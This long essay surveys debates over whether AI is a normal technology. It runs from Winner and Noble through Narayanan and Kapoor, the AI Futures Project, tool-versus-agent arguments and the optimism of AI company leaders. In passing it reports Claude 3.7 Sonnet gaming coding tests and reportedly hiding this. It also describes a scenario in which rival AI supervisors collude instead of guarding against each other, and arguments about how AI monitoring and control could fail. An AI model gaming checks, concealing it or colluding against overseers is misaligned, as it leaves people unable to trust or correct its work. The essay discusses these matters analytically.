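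*Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) objects that Caro's account rested on two interviews and that people could reach the beaches by other roads. It adds that almost all American parkways barred buses and lorries anyway, so Moses did not need low bridges to keep them out. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) reports a later comparison by the historian Thomas Campanella, who found that eastbound bridges on Moses's parkway had an average clearance of 2.73 metres, against 2.94 to 3.13 metres on three other parkways of the period. If all four parkways barred buses, the ban cannot explain why Moses built lower bridges, but the measurements do not show what his motive was.

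The American transport secretary, Pete Buttigieg, revived the debate in 2021 by repeating the story. *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (Brasuell, 2021) reports that the Washington Post's fact checker found reputable researchers on both sides. Winner's general argument doesn't depend on the bridges, because the harvester had political effects that required no secret purpose.

### Who controls the lathe

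The historian David Noble studied a case in which engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, such as lathes, which cut metal into parts. Skilled machinists had traditionally guided these tools by hand. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric and a few smaller firms developed "record-playback", in which a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements while a machinist made the first part, then guided the machine in making copies. In the rival system, numerical control, programmers used the blueprint to describe the part mathematically, calculated the path of the cutting tool and turned that path into coded instructions.

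Noble (1979) explains in *Social choice in machine design* that record-playback multiplied the machinist's skill, while numerical control bypassed it. The American air force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and committed to buying, installing and maintaining more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. It wanted complex aircraft parts and cared little about price, so manufacturers had no incentive to design a cheap version for small workshops. In *Forces of Production*, the book that grew out of this work, Noble argues that equally promising methods lost because they left skilled workers in control of production.

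Hanna (2023), in *Firms Begin Replacing Skilled Laborers with Automated Tools*, agrees that managers wanted more control, but also points to a shortage of machinists at a time when new aircraft needed extremely precise parts. The machines did not always have the effect Noble feared. In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tooling company, wrote that most numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where an experienced machinist still had to run them. James Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's book, also thought it overstated the harm to workers' skills. But he disputed Kuttner's figures, citing a 1983 survey in which plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of the equipment.

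Later evidence on the machines' effect on jobs is less favourable. Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2022), in *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, found that between 1970 and 2010 the industries most exposed to computerised tools became more productive and employed fewer production workers. Nobody knows how many jobs record-playback would have eliminated, because industry never adopted it widely.

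Kuttner's workshops fit Noble's theory better than they might seem to. Noble thought the balance of power between workers and managers affected both how a technology was designed and how it was used on the shop floor, so the results could differ from what the designers intended.

### Replacing people or helping them

Noble's two ways of automating a lathe resemble a choice that some economists and computer scientists see in AI. In *How AI Fails Us*, published a year before ChatGPT appeared, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticised the leading AI companies for trying to build autonomous systems that outperform people. They wanted funders to support technology that helps people work and cooperate, and gave Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments in digital democracy as examples.

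Siddarth and colleagues distinguish displacement, in which machines take over work, from reinstatement, in which technology creates new work for people. In the United States, the two roughly balanced between 1947 and 1987, and workers' share of national income held steady. Displacement then outpaced reinstatement, and the share fell. They cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality during that decline, but acknowledge that this automation did not use what people now call AI. The figures therefore support the claim that the direction of technology affects wages, but they do not show whether AI will displace more work than it creates.

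They also argue that pursuing autonomy concentrates power. If a company measures success by what a machine can do without people, it has reason to put its resources into the machine and involve as few people as possible. Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested, through OpenAI, in a language model built by about 150 staff. This resembles Engels's argument about the cotton mill, except that they blame the goal rather than the technique. They insist that "we are not locked into this trajectory" and think the same neural networks could be useful if companies built them into products that give people more power.

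The line between helping and replacing is hard to draw in practice. Software that lets one translator do the work of three helps that translator but may replace two others. Whether those two keep their jobs depends on how much more translation customers want at the lower price, which neither the software's designer nor the translator decides.

The writer Cory Doctorow puts less weight on design. He calls a person helped by a machine a "centaur" and a person who has to serve a machine a "reverse centaur". A delivery driver whose pace is set by an algorithm is a reverse centaur. In an interview quoted in ICWA's *Who serves whom?*, he says that a device's technical characteristics matter less than the power relationships of the people who use it. This is close to the position Winner warned against. Power explains why a delivery company wants to watch its drivers, but the company can do so only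 because somebody built software that records every stop.

### A technology like a market

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, compares AI with markets and bureaucracies rather than with lathes. *Understanding AI as a social technology* builds on his work with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans, which describes large language models as cultural and social technologies. A market condenses scattered information into prices, so a baker who sees that flour has become more expensive can use less of it without knowing anything about the harvest. A language model similarly condenses an enormous body of human writing into something people can consult.

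The comparison complicates the idea of choice. Buyers and sellers together produce a price that usually none of them chooses. If millions of people let the same few models draft their letters and summarise their news, public language and knowledge may change in ways that none of them wanted, even if each person's decision was sensible. Farrell thinks Narayanan and Kapoor offer few specific arguments about such changes. He also interprets slow adoption differently, stressing the political struggle over which changes should happen and who should benefit. His own account is mostly a research programme, which he says social scientists are not ready to carry out.

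The linguist Emily Bender objects to describing AI as one technology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a proposal for a 1956 summer research project, whose organisers needed a name that would tie together several unrelated problems and appeal to a funder. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, recommend products, match faces and generate text. She says these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that grouping them makes it look as if a single flexible machine does everything.

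That is less true of language models than of the rest of her list. One model can now translate, summarise and write code, tasks that once required different programs. But her point matters for anyone deciding how we should use AI, because the question is hard to answer without specifying the system. A person can decline to use a chatbot but cannot easily decline to have a camera match their face, and a law that suits one may be useless for the other.

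### Does "normal" mean inevitable?

The education writer Audrey Watters thinks even the word "normal" takes choices away. In a talk in November 2026, she argued that calling AI normal places it in a story in which science and technology always move towards progress. Drawing on Noble's history, she replied that companies and governments set the criteria scientists and engineers work to. She said that people who predict doom and people who predict abundance are both wrong to claim we have no choice.

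This misdescribes what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. In a passage Farrell quotes, they call the rejection of technological determinism one of their essay's core premises, because a technology's effects depend on how people respond to it. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, is about AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. Watters mentions the book and acknowledges that her reading of the later essay may be ungenerous.

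She has a better case against Narayanan and Kapoor's vocabulary. They call the things that slow AI down "bottlenecks", which implies that AI's spread ought to continue. In those terms, a school's decision that its pupils should write without AI looks like a delay. Winner would count it as a decision about whether to adopt the technology. But Narayanan and Kapoor's theory leaves room for such a refusal, and their policy advice is more about resilience than about spreading AI.

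### Whose choices?

The "we" in "how we use it" covers people with very different amounts of power, and users have little. The technology analyst Sara Watson, interviewed in the Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I'll take my iPod (if I can find it)* (2026), says people resent AI arriving in their devices and software upgrades without their consent. Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, adds that people struggle to turn it off in email and search engines, and that universities sign contracts worth millions of dollars while their students mock the results.

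Employers choose which systems their staff must work with, but they can choose only from what AI companies offer. Investors influence what those companies build. Private American investors put about $286 billion into AI in 2025, according to ICWA. Legislatures can change the incentives for all of them. Siddarth and colleagues argue, for example, that taxes which make machines artificially cheap compared with workers encourage firms to replace people. Governments also pay for research, as they did with the harvester and numerical control.

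When an employer uses software to set a warehouse worker's pace, the effects depend on how people use the software. Her manager could lower the target, the supplier could stop recording her breaks, and a legislature could limit how closely employers may monitor staff. She could ignore the target, but she might lose her job. Telling her that AI is a tool whose effects are up to us gives her no new option. If she and her colleagues bargain together, they may get a lower target that none of them could have obtained alone.

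Even a majority may be unable to slow AI down. A Pew survey reported by the Harvard Gazette found that 63% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. Some of them presumably use it anyway, since one person's refusal would hardly affect its pace. A firm that holds back may also lose business to a rival that does not.

Watson thinks opponents of data centres have found a way for local people to make a difference, especially when there are no state or federal rules. Developers need somewhere to build, and residents can organise town by town. But a town that turns away a data centre decides only what happens on its own land. The company may build elsewhere, and residents will still get the same AI in the next update to their phones.

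## The case that advanced AI will not be an ordinary technology

Winner and Noble wrote about machines that do nothing until somebody switches them on. People who expect advanced AI to break with history doubt that it will remain that kind of machine. They think companies have strong reasons to build systems that act for themselves, and that such systems could become far more capable than the people in charge of them. The AI Futures Project argued this at length in its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, though the argument about tools predates that reply.

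### Could AI stay a tool?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities. People kept asking it about the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make future superintelligent machines safe. The institute assumed that an advanced AI would pursue a goal of its own, so it hoped to work out one that would be harmless to people. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 brilliant people had checked a proof that the machine was safe, because one mistake could be fatal and nobody could test the theory first.

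Karnofsky suggested building AI without such a goal. Google Maps scores routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore, and it has no goal that deceiving the driver would serve. In his account, tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he thought they could leave out the instruction to act, however intelligent the system became.

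Some people told him that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He answered that programmers reckless enough to do so would not slow down for the institute's safety theory either, and that security was needed to stop them. His answer is a fair point against the institute, but it does not show that tools would keep up with agents.

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks AI systems would not remain just tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* first gives a commercial reason. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can at most double the program's speed. A competitor who removes the person escapes that limit. Customers also prefer results to advice. A traveller, for example, would rather be taken somewhere than given directions. In chess contests where people teamed up with computers, grandmasters at first chose most of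 the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From about 2007, human mistakes, even clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a program that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next learns more efficiently than one that takes what it is given. Similarly, a medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial does. But Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include choosing which part of a photograph to examine, which a program can do without any power to affect the outside world. The argument shows that capable systems will make many internal choices, but people can still decide what those systems may do in the world.

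The commercial argument has held up better, since companies now sell agents. Karnofsky's separation of the two steps helps explain why they could build them so easily, because programmers who can leave out the instruction to act can also put it back. A language model that only predicts text is close to his idea of a tool until somebody connects it to software that runs commands.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies will be tempted to hand whole jobs to AI, but expect them to hold back because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be profitable. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they admit that social media companies faced no such penalty, partly because it is hard to trace social harm to a recommendation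 algorithm. The harm from an AI agent that quietly cuts corners may be similarly hard to trace, unlike the harm from one that wrecks a customer's database.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky (a co-founder of the Singularity Institute) and Nate Soares, adds that developers may be unable to produce obedient tools even if they want to. Its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that engineers grow AI rather than craft it. They reward a model for succeeding at training tasks and get whatever habits led to success. Anthropic did not ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet to cheat at programming, but the model sometimes returned the answer a test expected without solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to become more driven as developers train them on harder tasks.

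The cheating is good evidence that training can produce behaviour nobody wanted, but weaker evidence that a model will pursue aims beyond its task. Narayanan and Kapoor think that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous. Their example is a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. This is reassuring only about programs that fail at their jobs, because a coding model that occasionally cheats is still useful enough to sell.

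### Who sets the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor took much of their evidence of slow adoption from hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project says these are the most cautious adopters, and that the most eager ones will determine how soon AI matters. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor has to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, while a doctor who wants ChatGPT to check a treatment plan can type it in. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

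Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures often lump risky uses together with mundane ones. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even that use sensible, since an unreliable system can still help catch errors.

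The AI Futures Project's forecast mainly requires AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI, so arguing about doctors' use of it won't settle the dispute. The group also questions whether hours of use measure influence, because a politician's aide could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in one session. It suspects this happened in the White House in 2025, though the government denies it.

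The normal-technology reply works well for most of the economy, where, for example, a law firm eager to use AI cannot make the courts move faster. It works less well for AI companies, which can use their own models without approval from a hospital board or a judge. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project objects that they cannot rule out an arms race by excluding it, especially when armed forces depend on civilian companies for their AI.

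Narayanan and Kapoor compare civilian AI to nuclear power. They point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not power stations. Accidents at power stations do most of their damage at home, and fear of them produced a public backlash. The comparison is sensible for a faulty welfare system, but less useful if governments want the same model for their welfare offices and their armies.

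### AI that does AI research

The AI Futures Project says its key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about self-improvement. In 2025 it expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that most claims about what AI cannot do would be irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted a gradual increase in automated research instead of a single moment of take-off. The group agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but says growth can be smooth and still extremely fast, just as the face of Mount Everest is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

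Narayanan and Kapoor say they wrote little about self-improvement because it would not remove the obstacles outside an AI system. For example, much of an organisation's knowledge is not written down, so AI would have to learn it through use, perhaps separately in each firm, and only where privacy rules allow.

The AI Futures Project thinks AI systems that learn more efficiently could get around some of these obstacles. In 2025, people were already having a few hundred million conversations a day with ChatGPT, from which such a system could learn a great deal about people and institutions. The group also expects a superintelligence to influence bureaucracies to cut red tape.

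The essay's claim that AI can learn from much less data rests partly on the fact that teenagers learn to drive within months. A reader who broadly agreed with the essay and had taught adults to ride motorcycles questioned this in a comment. Learners steer correctly through corners without anyone explaining the counterintuitive movements involved. The reader suggested that evolution may already have given people much of the machinery they need. If so, a few driving lessons are a poor measure of how little data a learner needs.

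Narayanan and Kapoor's reply is strongest where the delay is physical, as when researchers have to wait to see whether patients recover. It is weaker where the delay comes from people making decisions, since a very capable AI could help its owners persuade them. The reply is also in tension with a footnote in which Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improvement would make their whole thesis more likely to be wrong.

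### Is human ability the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can place AI and humans on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project responds by citing a partly joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. It is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is bigger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, the group says, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, though there may be no answer to whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

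The group also sees no reason to think the best humans are at the limit of ability. Someone looking for the best possible forecasters in 1980 might have picked professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better software then improved on them. The group admits that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most skills are.

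Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, since they expect human forecasters to keep improving with better data and tools, including AI. They deny only that computation will give AI the kind of lead over people that it has in chess. The history of forecasting is compatible with their view, because the improvements came from people using better methods.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on Substack, finds the comparison rigged. If people may always use AI, any improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people. The essay recalls that Garry Kasparov, who lost to the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, was still arguing in 2017 that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By then the human had been useless for about four years.

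The essay also rejects the idea that AI far outperforms people only where speed is decisive. AI predicts protein shapes much more accurately than earlier methods, and has proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for years. These are good counterexamples, though they do not show how well anyone can predict an election, where chance may limit both people and machines. The essay cites a projection that language models will match superforecasters by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not do meaningfully better.

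Its evidence on persuasion fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction less closely. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was usually more persuasive than people in debates when it had personal information about its opponent. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests in which people who change their minds lose nothing, or only have to give a £20 bonus to charity. Their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, which a debate doesn't test.

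### Guarding against something more capable

The AI Futures Project supports monitoring AI and restricting its access, at least while AI is roughly as capable as people. In its own scenario, a mediocre system of control helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But the group doubts that such measures would contain a much more capable AI. It cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divides all threats to computer security into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everybody else. In his account, a good password is enough protection from ordinary criminals, but nothing stops Mossad. Organisations that face foreign spies must also worry about whether their staff are loyal. The group thinks alignment matters for the same reason, and that the best plan is to avoid creating an AI that is such an enemy.

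Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop the danger earlier. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. Their methods include circuit breakers that halt a system when it passes a safety limit, and simpler, more reliable AI that supervises the less reliable kind. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a system they suspect.

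The Mossad analogy assumes a formidable and hostile AI, so it cannot show that one will exist. But it does show a weakness in relying on AI to supervise AI, since the supervisor may be untrustworthy too. In a scenario imagined by the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to defend against each other strike a deal instead.

It also questions whether companies will test AI as carefully as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a version of its chatbot Grok with an instruction to avoid political correctness, and the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. xAI briefly took the chatbot down, then restored it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the fault was obvious at once and that the system controlled nothing vital. But they had said that companies try a technology in less important work before relying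 on it for more, and xAI tested this version on the public.

### The dispute over speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out. In early 2025 astronomers estimated a 2% chance that an asteroid called YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032. That risk was speculative by this definition, because the asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements resolved the question. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, that risk is not speculative, because the uncertainty is mostly about events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid because the argument for it rests on assumptions about AI that researchers can investigate.

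The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent. A god who knew the future would put the chance of nuclear war at either 0% or 100%, just as with the asteroid. There is also no agreed method for calculating the chance of nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters elsewhere differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. A forecaster could start from the rate of one nuclear conflict in the past 80 years, but would have to abandon it if Vladimir Putin announced on television that he was starting a nuclear war. The group accepts that AI is harder to assess than nuclear war, but considers the difference one of degree.

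oliviahelens accepts the distinction for the sake of argument and says Narayanan and Kapoor apply it wrongly. The danger from AI depends on how billions of people, including attackers, will use it, and nobody can measure that in advance. This is right about misuse. Whether a particular way of training AI produces systems that seek power is more like the question about the asteroid, and researchers can look for an answer. Since AI risk contains both kinds of uncertainty, the category is a poor guide to policy. It would be one even if it were clear, because a 2% chance of an asteroid strike is a good reason to keep measuring and to think about what to do if the odds rise.

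The AI Futures Project's more damaging objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly. They want governments to guard against the erosion of social trust, although nobody knows whether AI will erode it or has a precise model of how it would. Narayanan and Kapoor could better defend themselves by comparing what each policy would do if AI turned out to be harmless. Supporting a free press would still be worthwhile, whereas limiting advanced AI to a few licensed companies would do damage.

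In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they distrust estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer larger ones are. Forecasters of AI extinction have no comparable observations. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more.

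A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true odds of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold, but scoring rules penalize each mistake only slightly. Under one common rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would have the better score. Under another, the Brier score, it would take about a trillion.

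Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, is more optimistic about learning from comparable cases. His comparisons gave starting estimates from 5% to 60% for how far AGI would come to control the resources humans control now, and he expected extinction to be considerably less likely. He describes the exercise as rough and dependent on subjective judgements. Such a wide range supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about precision, though even 5% would be alarming.

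The AI Futures Project thinks governments can act without a precise figure. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated from the rising number of cases. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast, even if they could not say what would prevent them. The AI Futures Project argues that people who dismiss speculative risks repeat the base-raters' mistake and treat great uncertainty as a guarantee of safety. It acknowledges that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, came to nothing.

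The pandemic is a good warning against waiting for proof when a danger may be growing fast. But by March 2020 people could count the infections, and earlier pandemics had shown what a virus could do. People can now count AI's new abilities and incidents of agents misbehaving, but predicting extinction from those takes more assumptions than predicting a million infections from a thousand. Narayanan and Kapoor also never told governments to ignore the danger, and the AI Futures Project admits that it inferred this advice from their argument.

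### Separating ignorance from chance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes replacing the single probability of doom with two numbers, "Belief" and "Plausibility". If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because at least one side has a star. Its Plausibility is 4/6, because you can rule out only two sides. If you had to give a single probability, you might go by the sides you had seen and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know, which here is what is on the three unseen sides.

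Lohn suggests asking AI experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they do not know, with the three figures adding up to one. An expert who gives a 25% probability of extinction might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0. That expert claims to know a great deal and thinks extinction unlikely. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. This expert has hardly any evidence, but also arrives at 25% because the evidence against extinction is three times as strong as the evidence for it. For the second expert, extinction has a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, which is the Belief plus the share that is unknown.

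The method supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a headline probability can mislead a government. It also supports the AI Futures Project's view that a shortage of evidence for a catastrophe is not evidence of safety. But a government cannot use it to decide how much money or freedom to give up when the two figures are so far apart.

### Preparing early

Narayanan and Kapoor see no point in planning for whatever follows the world they describe. Ohm, reviewing their work in Jotwell, takes this to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature and aimed at the wrong targets. The AI Futures Project answers that people often wish earlier generations had acted sooner, for example by prescribing fewer antibiotics or building more houses. Even if superintelligence were 50 years away, it would be a problem for people's children.

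Superintelligence, however, lacks the fairly obvious early remedies that antibiotics and housing had. This is a reason to be wary of detailed technical rules for machines nobody has designed, but not of research or incident reporting, which both sides want. Narayanan and Kapoor also hedge their most contested advice: they recommend promoting competition and open models cautiously, and want governments to be more prepared to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

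The AI Futures Project would start by restricting large companies, through regulation and treaties, because it expects them to reach dangerous capabilities long before open-source developers do. It does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving those companies alone. It argues that restricting them would also reduce the concentration of power that Narayanan and Kapoor fear, and it describes the two men as about 75% allies.

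### A tool that nobody fully understands

Ethan Zuckerman agrees with much of the normal-technology argument, but in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), he worries that the word "normal" makes AI sound as understandable as earlier technologies. When he learned to program more than 40 years ago, computers followed their instructions exactly, so a programmer could trace a wrong result to a mistake by checking the logic. Large AI models instead reproduce patterns from billions of documents, and their makers try to correct unwanted behavior by adding written instructions. A leaked set for Claude contained hundreds of rules.

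For about 24 hours in May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions with debunked claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci investigated, Grok produced what it presented as a hidden instruction to accept those claims. An engineer may have clumsily inserted such an instruction, or Grok may have made it up. Zuckerman found both explanations believable, and asking Grok could not settle which was true.

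His view does not require superintelligence or an AI with aims of its own. It still challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can control AI, because auditors who cannot predict a system's behavior may fail to test the situation in which it goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this unpredictability to slow adoption where mistakes are dangerous, but it did not stop xAI from releasing Grok to millions of users. xAI's engineers could still rewrite Grok's instructions or take it offline, which they could not count on doing with the systems that the AI Futures Project expects.

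## The case for building towards a radically better future

The heads of the leading AI companies share much of the AI Futures Project's forecast, but many of them want to build the AI that the project fears. They argue that if AI will soon outdo the best scientists, it could end most disease and much of the world's poverty.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes such a future in most detail in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He had avoided the subject, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they praise AI. He imagines an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would achieve in its first five to ten years.

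### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei thinks extra intelligence helps only until something else becomes the bottleneck, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Cells grow at their own pace, physicists lack data, nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days.

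He thinks biology would still speed up enormously. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A few researchers make most of these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

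Amodei guesses from this that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He doubts it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others. A weakness in his reasoning is that he looks only at ideas that worked. Many others may have looked as promising as CRISPR and failed, and researchers often need an experiment to tell which ideas will work.

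He expects the decade to bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall in cancer of 95% or more, and cures for most mental illness. He thinks human lifespan might also double to 150, and points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75. But he acknowledges that much of that gain came from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing itself, so the earlier trend is weak evidence that it can be done.

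### From discovery to treatment

A discovery helps patients only after somebody has turned it into a treatment and tested it. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the first stage shrinks to 0.4 years, and the total falls only from 10 years to 6.4. Instant discovery would save only about five more months.

That calculation covers a single drug. If AI also finds ten times as many drugs, and hospitals can test them at the same time, far more treatments will reach patients each year even though each still takes 6.4 years. The wait slows progress more when researchers need the results of one trial before they can design the next drug. If each round takes 6.4 years, they can complete only one in a decade.

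Amodei replies that testing need not take so long. He blames much of the delay on drugs that have only small effects. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and measuring so small a benefit takes a huge trial. As a rule, halving the effect quadruples the number of patients needed. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for Covid in nine months, and he thinks two might have been enough. If a very effective drug needed one year of testing, the total in the example would fall to 1.4 years, and a decade would allow seven rounds. His forecast therefore depends at least as much on faster trials as on cleverer scientists.

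Researchers could test the Covid vaccines quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that they soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. A drug against ageing could take decades to show its effect. Amodei hopes for reliable biological signs that would reveal early whether such a drug was working, but researchers would first have to show that those signs predict a longer life.

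He also expects AI to help people reform the institutions that slow medicine down. It might improve trial design, help create places with lighter rules, or produce laboratory models accurate enough to replace some tests on people. He notes that people generally use a drug once it exists, which isn't true of nuclear power.

### How much danger to accept

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, puts more weight on self-reinforcing growth. *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) describes a future in which AI speeds up AI research, robots build more robots, and the cost of intelligence falls towards the cost of the electricity it uses. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and thinks that with good government people could then, in theory, have anything else. He calls the change gentle because people get used to each advance as it arrives. He expects whole classes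 of jobs to disappear, but also expects the world to become rich enough to consider policies it could never afford before.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that technology is the only lasting source of growth and that free markets are the best way to direct it. He wants the Earth's population to grow to 50 billion or more, and many more people to then live on other planets. He says he is not a utopian, because he takes people as they are. Meyer (2023) disputes this in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*.

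The three men differ most over risk. Andreessen lists "existential risk", along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", among the names he says a campaign against technology has used. He says that slowing AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls such deaths "a form of murder". Altman wants developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and spread it widely, so that no person, company or country has too much of it. He does not say what they should do if they can build superintelligence before they can align it. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the AI blogger Zvi complained that Altman was reassuring people about a future that would go badly by default.

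Amodei returned to the dangers in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, even though politicians had become more interested in AI's opportunities. He feared that AI systems might turn on people, that a disturbed loner might use one to make a plague, and that a government or company might use them to seize power. He still thought the odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully. He wanted laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, and stricter rules later if the evidence of danger grew.

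Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented the essay as a warning to the world, but Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, counted Amodei among those arguing for faster AI development, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent. Both readings have some basis, since Amodei describes grave dangers and runs Anthropic, which is racing to build the technology. In 2024 he said that market forces seemed bound to produce AI and many of its benefits anyway, so he could do more good by working on the risks. This argument is less convincing because Anthropic is one of those market forces.

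Amodei and Andreessen also disagree about work. Andreessen relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because doing one task takes time from another. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. Amodei answers that if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, even the small cost of dealing with a person could exceed what that person contributes. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he thinks slow adoption will only delay the problem. Amodei's argument is stronger, because people can gain from trade, as comparative advantage shows, and still earn too little to live on.

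### Who would get the benefits

Radical medical progress could still fail to benefit most people. Andreessen is confident that it would benefit them, citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, with the rest going to everyone else. But that estimate does not show how the other 98% is divided between rich and poor, and a cure does little for people whose country cannot afford it.

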